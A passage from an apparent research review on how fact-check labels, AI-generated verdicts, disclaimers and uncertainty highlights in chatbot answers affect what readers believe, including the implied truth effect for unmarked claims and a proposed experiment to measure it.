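These effects may be overestimated. An earlier experiment by Pennycook and Rand found that a "Disputed" label lowered perceived accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. Clayton and colleagues suggest that their participants may have known their judgement was being tested, because they had already rated some political statements for accuracy. The effects may also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) found that warnings about fake news helped only briefly before partisan bias returned. Most experiments don't measure this fading, because they ask for a rating while the label is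 still on the screen.

A "false" label on a sentence in an AI answer would probably lower belief in that sentence, but this is inferred from experiments on headlines, and the size of the effect could be quite different. People often already have opinions about the topic of a political headline, while someone who asks a chatbot a question may know nothing about the subject and have less reason to resist the label.

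Social media companies label false posts because they are reluctant to delete what users wrote. An AI company has no such reason to keep a sentence that its own checker has found to be false, and would do better to correct it. The labels that make most sense in a chatbot are therefore "verified" and "could not be verified", which most of the headline experiments did not test.

### People who distrust the checker

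One might expect labels to fail with people who think fact-checkers are biased. Martel and Rand measured this distrust with eight questions, such as how often people can trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. They first tested the questions on 1,000 people and found that Republicans were more distrustful than Democrats. The partisan gap was wider among people who knew more about the news and scored higher on analytic thinking, so being poorly informed doesn't fully explain the distrust.

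The warnings worked even on the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, reducing their belief in false headlines by 12.9% and their willingness to share them by 16.7%. These effects were about half the average for belief and two-thirds of the average for sharing.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research summary, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), lists several possible reasons. People may distrust how fact-checkers choose their targets but still consider them competent. They may worry that sharing a story marked as false will hurt their reputation, which could explain why the warnings' effect on sharing held up better than their effect on belief. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly to show which side they are on. The warning may also prompt people to look harder at the headline and notice the problem.

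The last possibility would be the most encouraging for AI answers, because people who examine a claim themselves might also notice when the label is wrong. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

Even an openly partisan fact-checker can be persuasive. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, showed 216 people warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". Both lowered belief in false headlines. The effect was larger for headlines that suited the participant's own politics, perhaps because people believed those more to begin with, which left more room for belief to fall.

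Conservatives were especially likely to change their minds when the liberal checker rejected a false headline that favoured liberals, possibly because the checker had nothing to gain from that verdict. If so, people might also give more weight to a chatbot's verdict when it goes against the interests of the company that made it, but that is speculation.

### Warnings from AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform

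*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a May 2023 experiment on whether it matters who issues a warning. Horne analysed responses from 2,049 American Facebook or Twitter users, who each saw eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the others, every false post had a warning from the platform, other users, professional fact-checkers or an "AI tool". Participants rated their trust in each post and their willingness to share it, and Horne converted both ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

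The middle columns of the table show how much each warning lowered the ratings of false posts. The last column shows the drop in trust, in standard deviations, only for people with low trust in news organisations.

| Source of the warning | Drop in trust | Drop in willingness to share | Effect on trust among people who distrust the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.144 | 0.064 | 0.471 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.213 |
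| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044 (not significant) | 0.198 |
| Platform | 0.100 | 0.069 | Not significant |

Labels from every source lowered trust. The overall effect was fairly small for both the AI tool (0.425 standard deviations) and the platform (0.272). The AI tool's effect was slightly larger, but no two sources differed significantly after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. Willingness to share had little room to fall because most people were already unwilling to share the posts.

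The warnings differed most clearly among people who distrusted the news, for whom the AI tool's warning was significantly more effective than any other, perhaps because they didn't associate it with journalists. People who trusted news organisations responded about equally to all four warnings.

Horne cites a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues that found a different order, with fact-checkers' labels discouraging sharing the most and AI labels the least. That experiment measured only sharing, and in Horne's experiment the differences between sources on sharing were tiny. Public attitudes to AI may also have changed between 2020 and 2023, and again since, so the AI tool's small lead is a weak reason to choose one checker over another.

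These results may not apply to labels on AI answers. Horne's AI tool judged posts by other people, and its warnings were always right. When a chatbot marks its own answer as "verified", a reader who doubts the answer has much the same reason to doubt the label.

### When an AI gives the verdict

People now ask chatbots to check claims, and the verdict they get is itself an AI answer. The evidence here is therefore direct.

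DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long obsolete. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's fact check under each one, some could click to see it, and some saw fact checks by people. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

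ChatGPT was much better at recognising false headlines than true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 | 0 |
| "False" | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

One study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. It was 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's fact checks, but that difference was not statistically significant.

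ChatGPT's errors did affect belief. When it labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it expressed uncertainty about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it rose by 9.8 points.

The table suggests that rise was reasonable. Of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT rated "unsure", 13 were true, so someone who knew this pattern should have taken "unsure" as fairly good evidence that a headline was true. "False" was weaker evidence than it sounds. Four of the 22 headlines with that verdict were true, so a reader with no other information should have put the chance that it was right at 82%. Participants had no way of knowing either figure. An "unsure" verdict can therefore mislead readers even when it accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, unless they know which kinds of claim usually get that verdict.

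The human fact checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it had little chance to do the same. The comparison therefore does not show that people prefer human checkers.

Among participants who could choose whether to open fact checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. People who opened a fact check were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have clicked on headlines they already found plausible, and the researchers warn that this comparison can't show that the fact checks caused the difference.

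#### A better checker in 2026

A newer experiment used a much more accurate AI. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with the chatbot, and then rated it again. The chatbot had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources.

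The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which used different news outlets and instructions. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, and in the second, 293 people chose one. The chatbot correctly identified 85% to 91% of the false headlines and 80% to 91% of the true ones, depending on the version and the study.

The table shows the average change in trust, with the first study's figure before the second's.

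| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines | Change in trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93, +1.09 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

Correct verdicts shifted people's trust in headlines by almost a full point in the right direction. A mistaken "False" reduced trust in true headlines slightly more than a correct "False" reduced trust in false ones. A mistaken "True", however, raised trust in false headlines less than half as much as a correct "True" raised trust in true ones. People may have kept some of their own doubts, or the chatbot's arguments may have been weaker when the evidence contradicted its verdict.

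The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty had raised belief in false headlines in the earlier experiment. The wording probably contributes to this difference, because "unverifiable" sounds like a criticism of the headline, while ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it. These results suggest that when a product can't check a claim, the wording its designers choose to say so can either raise or lower belief in the claim.

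The two experiments are easier to reconcile when we consider each chatbot's accuracy. In He and colleagues' experiment, correct verdicts on true headlines raised trust about as much as mistaken ones lowered it, so the chatbot raises average trust in true headlines as long as it calls more of them true than false. GPT-5.1 called far more of them true than false, while ChatGPT 3.5 called three true headlines true and four false. Even when average trust rises, people who see a mistaken verdict aren't helped, and they have no way of knowing it is mistaken.

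The chatbot's political slant made little difference. In the first study, a chatbot that people saw as politically distant was less effective at raising trust in true headlines that were also far from their own views. There was no such pattern for false headlines. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the verdict itself. Participants had to talk to the chatbot, so they also read its explanation and sources. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), which included a control group, beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points among people who received personalised replies from an AI and 0.1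 points among those who did not.

#### Verdicts on social media

On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Some users seem to tag the chatbot to mock the person who posted, but most requests appear to reflect real doubt.

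*Fact-check?* also describes a test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The low agreement may be due more to the posts than to Grok. Many posts mix facts with opinion or leave out context, and a one-word verdict on such a post will look more certain than the evidence allows.

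AI verdicts can also reach people who didn't ask for them. *Asking Grok* (2026) notes that everyone who reads a conversation can see Grok's replies, although according to *Fact-check?* these replies often have small audiences. AI also writes for Community Notes, the system in which X users add corrections to posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report by the publication Indicator that eight AI bots now write half of these notes. *Asking Grok* cites research by Chae and Tewksbury in which knowing that AI was involved did not necessarily make AI fact checks less persuasive to readers.

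### General warnings and "AI can make mistakes"

Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning, which applies to everything on the page. Some participants read this warning, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news, before they saw any headlines. It lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale, about a third of the effect of the "Disputed" tag, and that of true headlines by 0.12 points. The difference between these two figures could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the warning helped people tell true headlines from false ones. It also didn't make the tags more effective.

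The general warning no longer seemed to lower belief in true headlines when some false headlines also had a "Rated false" tag. In that group, its estimated effect on true headlines was about +0.02 instead of −0.12, perhaps because the tags showed people which headlines the warning was about. The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant with the "Disputed" tag, so it needs further testing.

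Direct tests on AI answers suggest that a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" often has no measurable effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 508 people use a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more. Similarly, Liao and Sundar found that a small warning icon did not make people more sceptical of false health information.

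Some readers take a disclaimer as a good sign. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers on information about AI, finance and medicine. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence almost identically in all three, at 3.24, 3.27 and 3.23, and still rated the AI-generated information as fairly credible. One participant said they were more confident in the AI because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limitations. Others seem not to have noticed the disclaimer, as often happens with notices that people see all the time. These ratings are people's opinions of the disclaimers, so they are weaker evidence of an effect than a comparison with people who saw none.

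A disclaimer may have more effect if it concerns the decision the reader is about to make. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of reducing overreliance on an LLM's advice, including a disclaimer about relying on it and highlights on uncertain text. With all three, people tended to follow the advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer helped people judge when to follow the advice, and only on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The highlights had the least effect on reliance, and people liked the system less with them.

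## What readers infer about the claims left unmarked

A flag on one claim can change what readers think of the claims around it. Suppose a chatbot gives five facts about the Loire and shades one red. Readers will probably doubt the shaded fact, but they may also assume the other four were checked and found correct. Psychologists use the term "implied truth effect" for this increased belief in unmarked claims.

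Readers' extra belief in the other four facts does no harm if those facts are true. But if the checker missed an error among them, the flags make readers more confident in that error.

### Untagged headlines beside tagged ones

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, named the effect and tested it in two experiments. In the first, in July and August 2017, 5,271 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them true. A control group saw no tags. The other group saw Facebook's "Disputed" tag on six of the 12 false headlines. Some of this group saw it on one set of six and the rest on the other, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same headline when it was tagged, when it was untagged alongside tagged ones, and when it appeared in the control group.

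The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 ("not at all accurate") to 1 ("very accurate").

| Headlines | Control group | Tagged | Untagged, among tagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.229 |
| True | 0.530 | – | 0.542 |

The tags raised belief in untagged headlines by about 0.01, and this increase did not differ significantly between true and false headlines. It was tiny, about a third as large as the fall in belief in the tagged headlines, but statistically significant because there were so many participants.

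The second experiment, in February 2019, was about sharing. The 1,568 participants all used social media and were willing to share political content. They saw 32 headlines, half of them true, and read beforehand that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of them. A control group saw the headlines without labels. Another group saw "FALSE" stamped in red on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

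| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines without stamps. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and reversed it slightly.

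The effects were larger than in the first experiment, perhaps because the stamps were easier to notice and the instructions explained them. People may also worry about what their friends will think if they share a false story, so an unstamped headline may seem safer to share even to someone who doesn't quite believe it. The sharing figures are therefore weaker evidence about belief than the first experiment's ratings.

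Pennycook and colleagues also asked participants what a missing mark meant. In the first experiment, 21.5% of those asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines. In the second, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought so, even though the instructions said that an unstamped headline might not have been checked. In the group that saw both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps, 16.0% thought so.

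The researchers warn that if fact-checkers tag fewer than about a third of false headlines, the tags could increase belief in false news overall. The break-even point depends on which results one uses. If $t$ is the share of false headlines with a tag, the total fall in belief equals the total rise when

$$t \times \text{fall for tagged headlines} = (1-t) \times \text{rise for untagged headlines}$$

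With the figures for false headlines, $t$ is about 21% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. This assumes that a missing tag would influence people just as much if fact-checkers tagged very few headlines. It probably wouldn't, because a missing tag means less when tags are rare.

### How much extra belief is warranted

Readers have good reason to believe unmarked claims somewhat more, because a checker that removes errors from the unmarked group makes that group more accurate.

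Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. A checker flags 40% of the wrong claims (80) and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones (also 80). That leaves 720 correct and 120 wrong claims unmarked, so an unmarked claim has about an 86% chance (720/840) of being correct, compared with 80% for any claim before the check.

In general, let $p$ be the share of all claims that are correct, $q$ the share of errors that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of correct claims that it flags. Then

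$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

A reader who knows all three values should raise their belief in an unmarked claim from 80% to 86%. A reader who thinks the checker catches 90% of errors will raise it to 97%. Only about a third of that rise is warranted, and the rest comes from overrating the checker. Among the 840 unmarked claims, this reader would expect about 23 errors, but there are 120.

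A missing flag multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by $(1-f)/(1-q)$. In this example the right multiplier is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, but the reader who overrates the checker uses 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the checker flags correct and wrong claims equally often, the multiplier is 1, and a missing flag should not change what readers believe about the claim.

How much the mistake matters depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the table, the checker still flags 40% of errors and 10% of correct claims.

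| Share of all claims that are correct | Share of unmarked claims that are correct | Belief of a reader who thinks the checker catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% |

A reader who overrates the checker misjudges the accuracy of unmarked claims by only a few percentage points when the chatbot is very accurate, but by 30 points on hard questions, where half the claims may be wrong.

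A well-informed reader benefits from the flags overall, even though each of the 120 missed errors becomes more believable. Flagged claims are right half the time, so this reader's belief in the 80 flagged errors falls from 80% to 50%, while belief in the 120 missed ones rises from 80% to 86%. Average belief across all 200 errors falls from 80% to 71%. The main danger for a reader who overrates the checker is looking up too few claims. Someone who thinks a drug dose is 86% likely to be right may still check it, but at 97% they may not.

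The same arithmetic shows that people in the headline experiments were not especially gullible. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 untagged headlines (67%) were true, compared with 50% of all headlines, so a missing tag should have doubled people's odds that a headline was true. Someone who gave a headline a 22% chance of being true should have raised that to 36%, but the average rating rose by only about 0.01. Accuracy ratings aren't quite probabilities, but the gap is so large that the average participant almost certainly inferred too little from a missing tag. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that many people didn't notice the tags or didn't understand them.

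When the researchers stamped only false headlines in the second experiment, 80% of the unstamped headlines were true. When they used both kinds of stamp, four true and four false headlines were left unstamped, so the share fell back to 50% and a missing stamp carried no information. This explains why adding "TRUE" stamps should remove the effect, but not why people became less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends on more than perceived accuracy.

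They reach the same conclusion with a more general model, in which the reader has beliefs about how likely fact-checkers are to have checked a headline and how often they make mistakes. Whatever those beliefs are, a reader who follows the rules of probability will believe a headline more when it has no warning. Sensible readers would therefore show the implied truth effect, which is an error only when they misjudge the fact-checkers.

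### Other tests of the effect

The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Clayton and colleagues compared the "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags in May 2017 and left some false headlines untagged. They found that the tags did not affect how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were.

This result doesn't contradict the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. Clayton and colleagues had about half as many participants and showed each of them nine headlines instead of 24. On their four-point scale, the effect Pennycook and colleagues found would be a rise of about 0.03 points, which a study of that size could easily miss. Still, the result suggests that ordinary tags on headlines don't have a large implied truth effect.

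Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with labels on AI-generated images. The labels made people more willing to believe false claims shown with unlabeled photographs. Claims with real and AI-generated images were equally likely to be true, so the extra belief was unwarranted. People may therefore treat a missing label as a sign that a claim is true, even when the labels were not meant to judge whether claims are true.

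### What a missing mark can mean in an AI answer

A headline without a warning has either passed a check or never been checked. In an AI answer, a missing mark can also mean other things.

Software can give every word or sentence a confidence score and highlight only those below some cut-off. An unlabelled headline may never have been checked, whereas an unmarked sentence has been, though possibly without any outside evidence. Without such evidence, a sentence goes unmarked because the model gave its wording a high probability or repeated the claim consistently when asked again, so a mistake that the model makes every time stays unmarked.

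It may also be unclear how much of a sentence a mark covers. If only "1,006 km" is shaded in "The Loire, at 1,006 km, is the longest river in France", some readers will doubt the length but accept that the river is the longest. Others may doubt the whole sentence, since an error in the length might change which river is longest. Software can mark only words that are present, so it can't highlight a dangerous side effect that an answer about a drug leaves out. If that answer has no marks, it may look complete.

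Readers already seem inclined to trust claims that carry no mark. One person interviewed by Warren, Augenstein and colleagues suggested that a chatbot could put doubtful passages in bold with the note "bolded parts, please fact-check". This would save time, but it also implies that the rest needs no checking. In their survey of 1,000 chatbot users, the average response to "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" was 3.10 on a five-point scale, close to neutral. Many people could therefore become more trusting if flags elsewhere in an answer suggest that it has been checked.

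Highlights on AI-written code can miss the real error. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct code written by Codex, a long-obsolete OpenAI model from 2022. They compared plain code with code that highlighted either the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability or the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

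In one piece of code, the model wrote "1" where it should have written "-1". The probability highlights marked the name of the function but not this error. A function can have many reasonable names, so the model gave each of them a low probability, although the one it chose wasn't necessarily wrong.

Across a variety of measures, the highlights based on token probabilities were no better than plain code. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits with highlights that Vasconcelos and colleagues had built from other programmers' edits to the same code. A product couldn't offer highlights nearly that good for new code, because it wouldn't have such edits to draw on. Highlights can evidently help when they point to the right places, but a product that uses raw token probabilities would mark many harmless choices and leave some confident errors unmarked. Readers can't see from the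 display how often either happens.

### Shaded words, scored steps and whole-answer scores

A single score covers the whole answer, while marks on individual words leave the most text unmarked. Villavicencio and colleagues compared the two most directly, in an experiment on medical questions where half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Display | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy | Confidence in own answers (1–5) |
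|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI statistically significantly more often overall than people who saw no uncertainty information (73.0% vs. 67.4%). Agreement was about six percentage points higher for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the displays.

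The implied truth effect could explain the odd finding that warnings about doubtful words make people agree with the AI more. If only a few words are red, readers may assume that the rest of the answer has been checked. Participants could also raise the threshold for shading, which would leave even more of the answer unmarked. Villavicencio and colleagues themselves suggest that word-level marks provide "local reassurance".

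Other explanations fit equally well. People may have trusted the AI more because it seemed open about its doubts, or they may have paid little attention to the shading. Some called it "visual noise", but others called it an "attention guide", and one wrote that many red words made them want to double-check. The researchers asked how confident people were in each answer as a whole and found no significant difference between the displays. They did not ask separately about the unshaded parts, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

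The diagram that scored each step left no argument unmarked, and it had a different effect. People who saw it agreed with the AI no more often than people who saw no uncertainty, but they checked less. They opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a kind of internal check that could replace an external one. Marking every claim can therefore also make people feel that the answer has already been checked, even when, as here, the scores came from the model itself.

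These differences could come from how finely each display divided the answer, how its scores were produced, or how it looked. The word shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used numbers the model generated as text. The researchers chose the usual method for each level of detail and removed obvious conflicts between the scores, which makes the displays realistic but doesn't separate the three possible causes.

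### Marking everything or only the doubtful parts

If readers misinterpret unmarked text, designers could mark all of it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with highlighting only the doubtful parts, in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text that they could assume was accurate. Each part of the answer had a score for how well it matched the source. One design coloured every part on a scale from red to green according to its score. Another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5. A third underlined every part in colour and printed the scores as numbers. Each design had two versions, one that marked phrases and one that marked single terms.

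The table shows average trust in the AI on a scale from 1 to 7 for the plain answer and the first two designs.

| Display | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 |
| Only doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 |

All these displays raised trust, although about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. In that experiment, people trusted the AI about as much when everything was coloured as when only the doubtful parts were. In the second, they trusted it somewhat more when everything was coloured. They also liked that approach best, as long as the colours applied to phrases. When every term was coloured, the second experiment's answers were harder to check than plain ones, perhaps because there were many more marks.

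Do and colleagues argue that the colours helped people adjust their trust. People who initially rated the answer as inaccurate came to trust the AI more, and those who had missed its errors came to trust it less. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because people grouped by an extreme first rating tend to give later ratings closer to the average even when nothing has changed. The group that missed the errors was also small, with 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other. Everyone saw the plain answer first, so the order may explain some of the general rise in trust.

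These ratings are about the AI as a whole. They show that people don't necessarily trust an AI less when it highlights its mistakes, but they don't show whether people believed the unhighlighted phrases more.

A related experiment in *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) came closer to measuring that. In it, 148 IBM employees read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether a single statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions.

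| Version of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts in orange | 66% | 37% |
| Sound parts in blue | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed and replaced by "[..]" | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 56% |

The researchers placed the marks according to human labels for each fact, so a participant who followed the colours could have judged nearly every statement correctly. But participants who saw orange highlights did significantly worse than those who saw answers with the doubtful parts removed or made vague. They also did worse than participants who saw no highlights, though that difference could be due to chance. The orange group may have done badly because fewer of them opened the Wikipedia page, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

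In the orange version, the correct statements were unmarked. An implied truth effect would therefore make people less likely to reject correct statements, and Do and Geyer found no significant difference in how often people rejected them. But each version had only about 30 participants, who made four judgements each, so the experiment could have missed quite a large effect. It also couldn't show any harm from believing unmarked text, because all the errors were marked.

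Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful content can be better than highlighting it. With a real checker, however, hiding has the same weakness. If a chatbot is 80% accurate, and the checker catches 40% of its errors but also removes 10% of its correct claims, the remaining text is still only 86% correct. Readers who see "[..]" may infer that the errors have been removed and trust the rest too much. A vague rewrite avoids this because it leaves no marks, but readers also get no warning that 14% of the remaining claims are wrong.

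### Marking the claims that passed

Another solution is to mark verified claims as well as doubtful ones, as with the "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment. Readers can then assume that the checker could not determine whether an unmarked claim is true.

In the earlier example, a chatbot makes 800 correct and 200 wrong claims, and a checker flags 80 of each. If the checker also marks another 400 correct claims and 20 wrong ones as "verified", 95% of the verified claims are correct. That leaves 320 correct and 100 wrong claims unmarked, so 76% of the unmarked claims are correct. This is slightly below the 80% for all claims, so a missing mark no longer gives readers any reason to be more confident.

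The stamps worked when people were deciding which headlines to share, but there is less reason to expect them to work in AI answers. In Do and Geyer's experiment, all the correct facts and none of the wrong ones were marked in blue, yet people who saw the marks judged statements no more accurately than people who saw no marks. Those who saw the marks may not have inferred that the unmarked facts were wrong.

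Highlights that show support can also be too persuasive. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. People with limited time recognised correct answers faster and more accurately, but when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince them that it was right. An answer can use all the facts in the question and still draw the wrong conclusion, which is not highlighted.

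### Attention to the unmarked text

Flags may also lead people to skip the unmarked text. Someone who doesn't read a sentence closely won't notice an error in it, regardless of how accurate they would rate it if asked.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested U-Lens, a system that picks out doubtful parts of a long AI answer, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, had to prepare an answer for a teammate and could check only five statements. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

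On average, people using U-Lens used only 0.13 of their five checks on claims without an error and finished in 22 minutes, compared with 1.75 checks and 29 minutes when every sentence had a label. Judgements about the checked claims were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In interviews, several participants said they paid less attention to the unmarked parts of an answer. One said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Another said that if U-Lens left a sentence with an error unmarked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems in the unmarked parts. The marks also led participants to find errors. Thirteen of the 18 said U-Lens had marked details they would normally have assumed were correct.

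The efficiency figures could themselves encourage people to overrate the system. They show that the claims people checked were usually wrong, but readers of unmarked text need to know what share of the wrong claims the system marked, which can be very different. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrong, and flags 100, of which 92 are wrong. Anyone who looks up the flagged claims will find that the checker is right 92% of the time. But it has missed 108 of the 200 errors, and only 88% of the unmarked claims are correct. A reader who assumes that it also catches 92% of errors will think that 98% of the unmarked claims are correct.

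People could plausibly come to overrate a checker in everyday use because they look up the claims it flags but seldom the ones it leaves unmarked. They find real errors in the flagged claims, which builds their trust, and rarely discover the errors the checker missed.

Mei and colleagues recommend that systems state clearly what they have and have not checked, keep the unmarked text easy to reach, and let people switch between focused checking and reading the full answer. They did not test whether such a statement changes how people treat unmarked text. In the headline experiment, many people misunderstood unstamped headlines even after reading an explanation, so a sentence in small print may not be enough.

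### The missing experiment

None of these AI studies measured belief in unmarked errors when other errors in the same answer were flagged. Villavicencio and colleagues measured agreement with whole answers, Do and colleagues measured trust in the AI, and Mei and colleagues used interviews to learn what people thought of unmarked text. Do and Geyer asked about single statements, but they flagged every error. The size of the implied truth effect in AI answers is therefore unknown.

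An experiment to measure it could work as follows:

1. Researchers prepare long answers on subjects that participants know little about, with 80% of the claims correct.
2. They choose at random which errors to flag, so that the same error has a flag for some participants and none for others. A control group sees the answers without any flags.
3. For one group the flags cover 40% of the errors, and for another group they cover 90%. In both groups, 10% of the correct claims also have a flag.
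4. Participants estimate the probability that each claim is correct, whether or not it has a flag. At the end, they estimate what share of the errors the checker caught.

The control group would show how much people believe the same claims without flags. Of the unmarked claims, 86% would be correct in the group with 40% coverage and 97% in the group with 90% coverage. If people's average belief in unmarked claims were 97% in both groups, it would be accurate in the 90% group and 11 percentage points too high in the 40% group. The final question would show whether people had overrated the checker or had thought too highly of the chatbot from the start.

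Further groups could see a "verified" mark on some claims, or a sentence such as "This check finds about four in ten errors". Repeating the experiment with flags from a real checker would also be worthwhile. The errors that real checkers miss are probably more convincing than errors left unmarked at random, so readers would be less likely to catch them on their own.

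## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong

Even a reader who interprets a confidence display as its designers intended can be misled if the number is wrong. Many current models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, so a product that displayed their figures unadjusted would often mislead readers.

Researchers have studied, in separate experiments, parts of what happens after an AI answer is shown with the wrong confidence, but none has traced a single error from a user's screen to the other people it reaches.

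| Link in the chain | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong confidence leads to worse decisions | Measured in randomised experiments |
| The AI's confidence changes readers' self-confidence | Measured, but only with a well-calibrated AI and without a comparison group |
| Confident errors reduce later trust | Measured within one session, with people who learned the right answers |
| Readers pass misplaced certainty on to others | Conjecture |

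### Percentages that are ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's average confidence while keeping its accuracy fixed. They asked 126 participants whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got about 65% right without help. The simulated AI got 70% right for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on which of three groups of 42 the participant was in. Its confidence on a single photograph could be up to 15 percentage points above or below the average.

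For each photograph, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They did this for ten practice photographs and then 30 more, without learning which answers were right. After the ten practice photographs, the researchers asked them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

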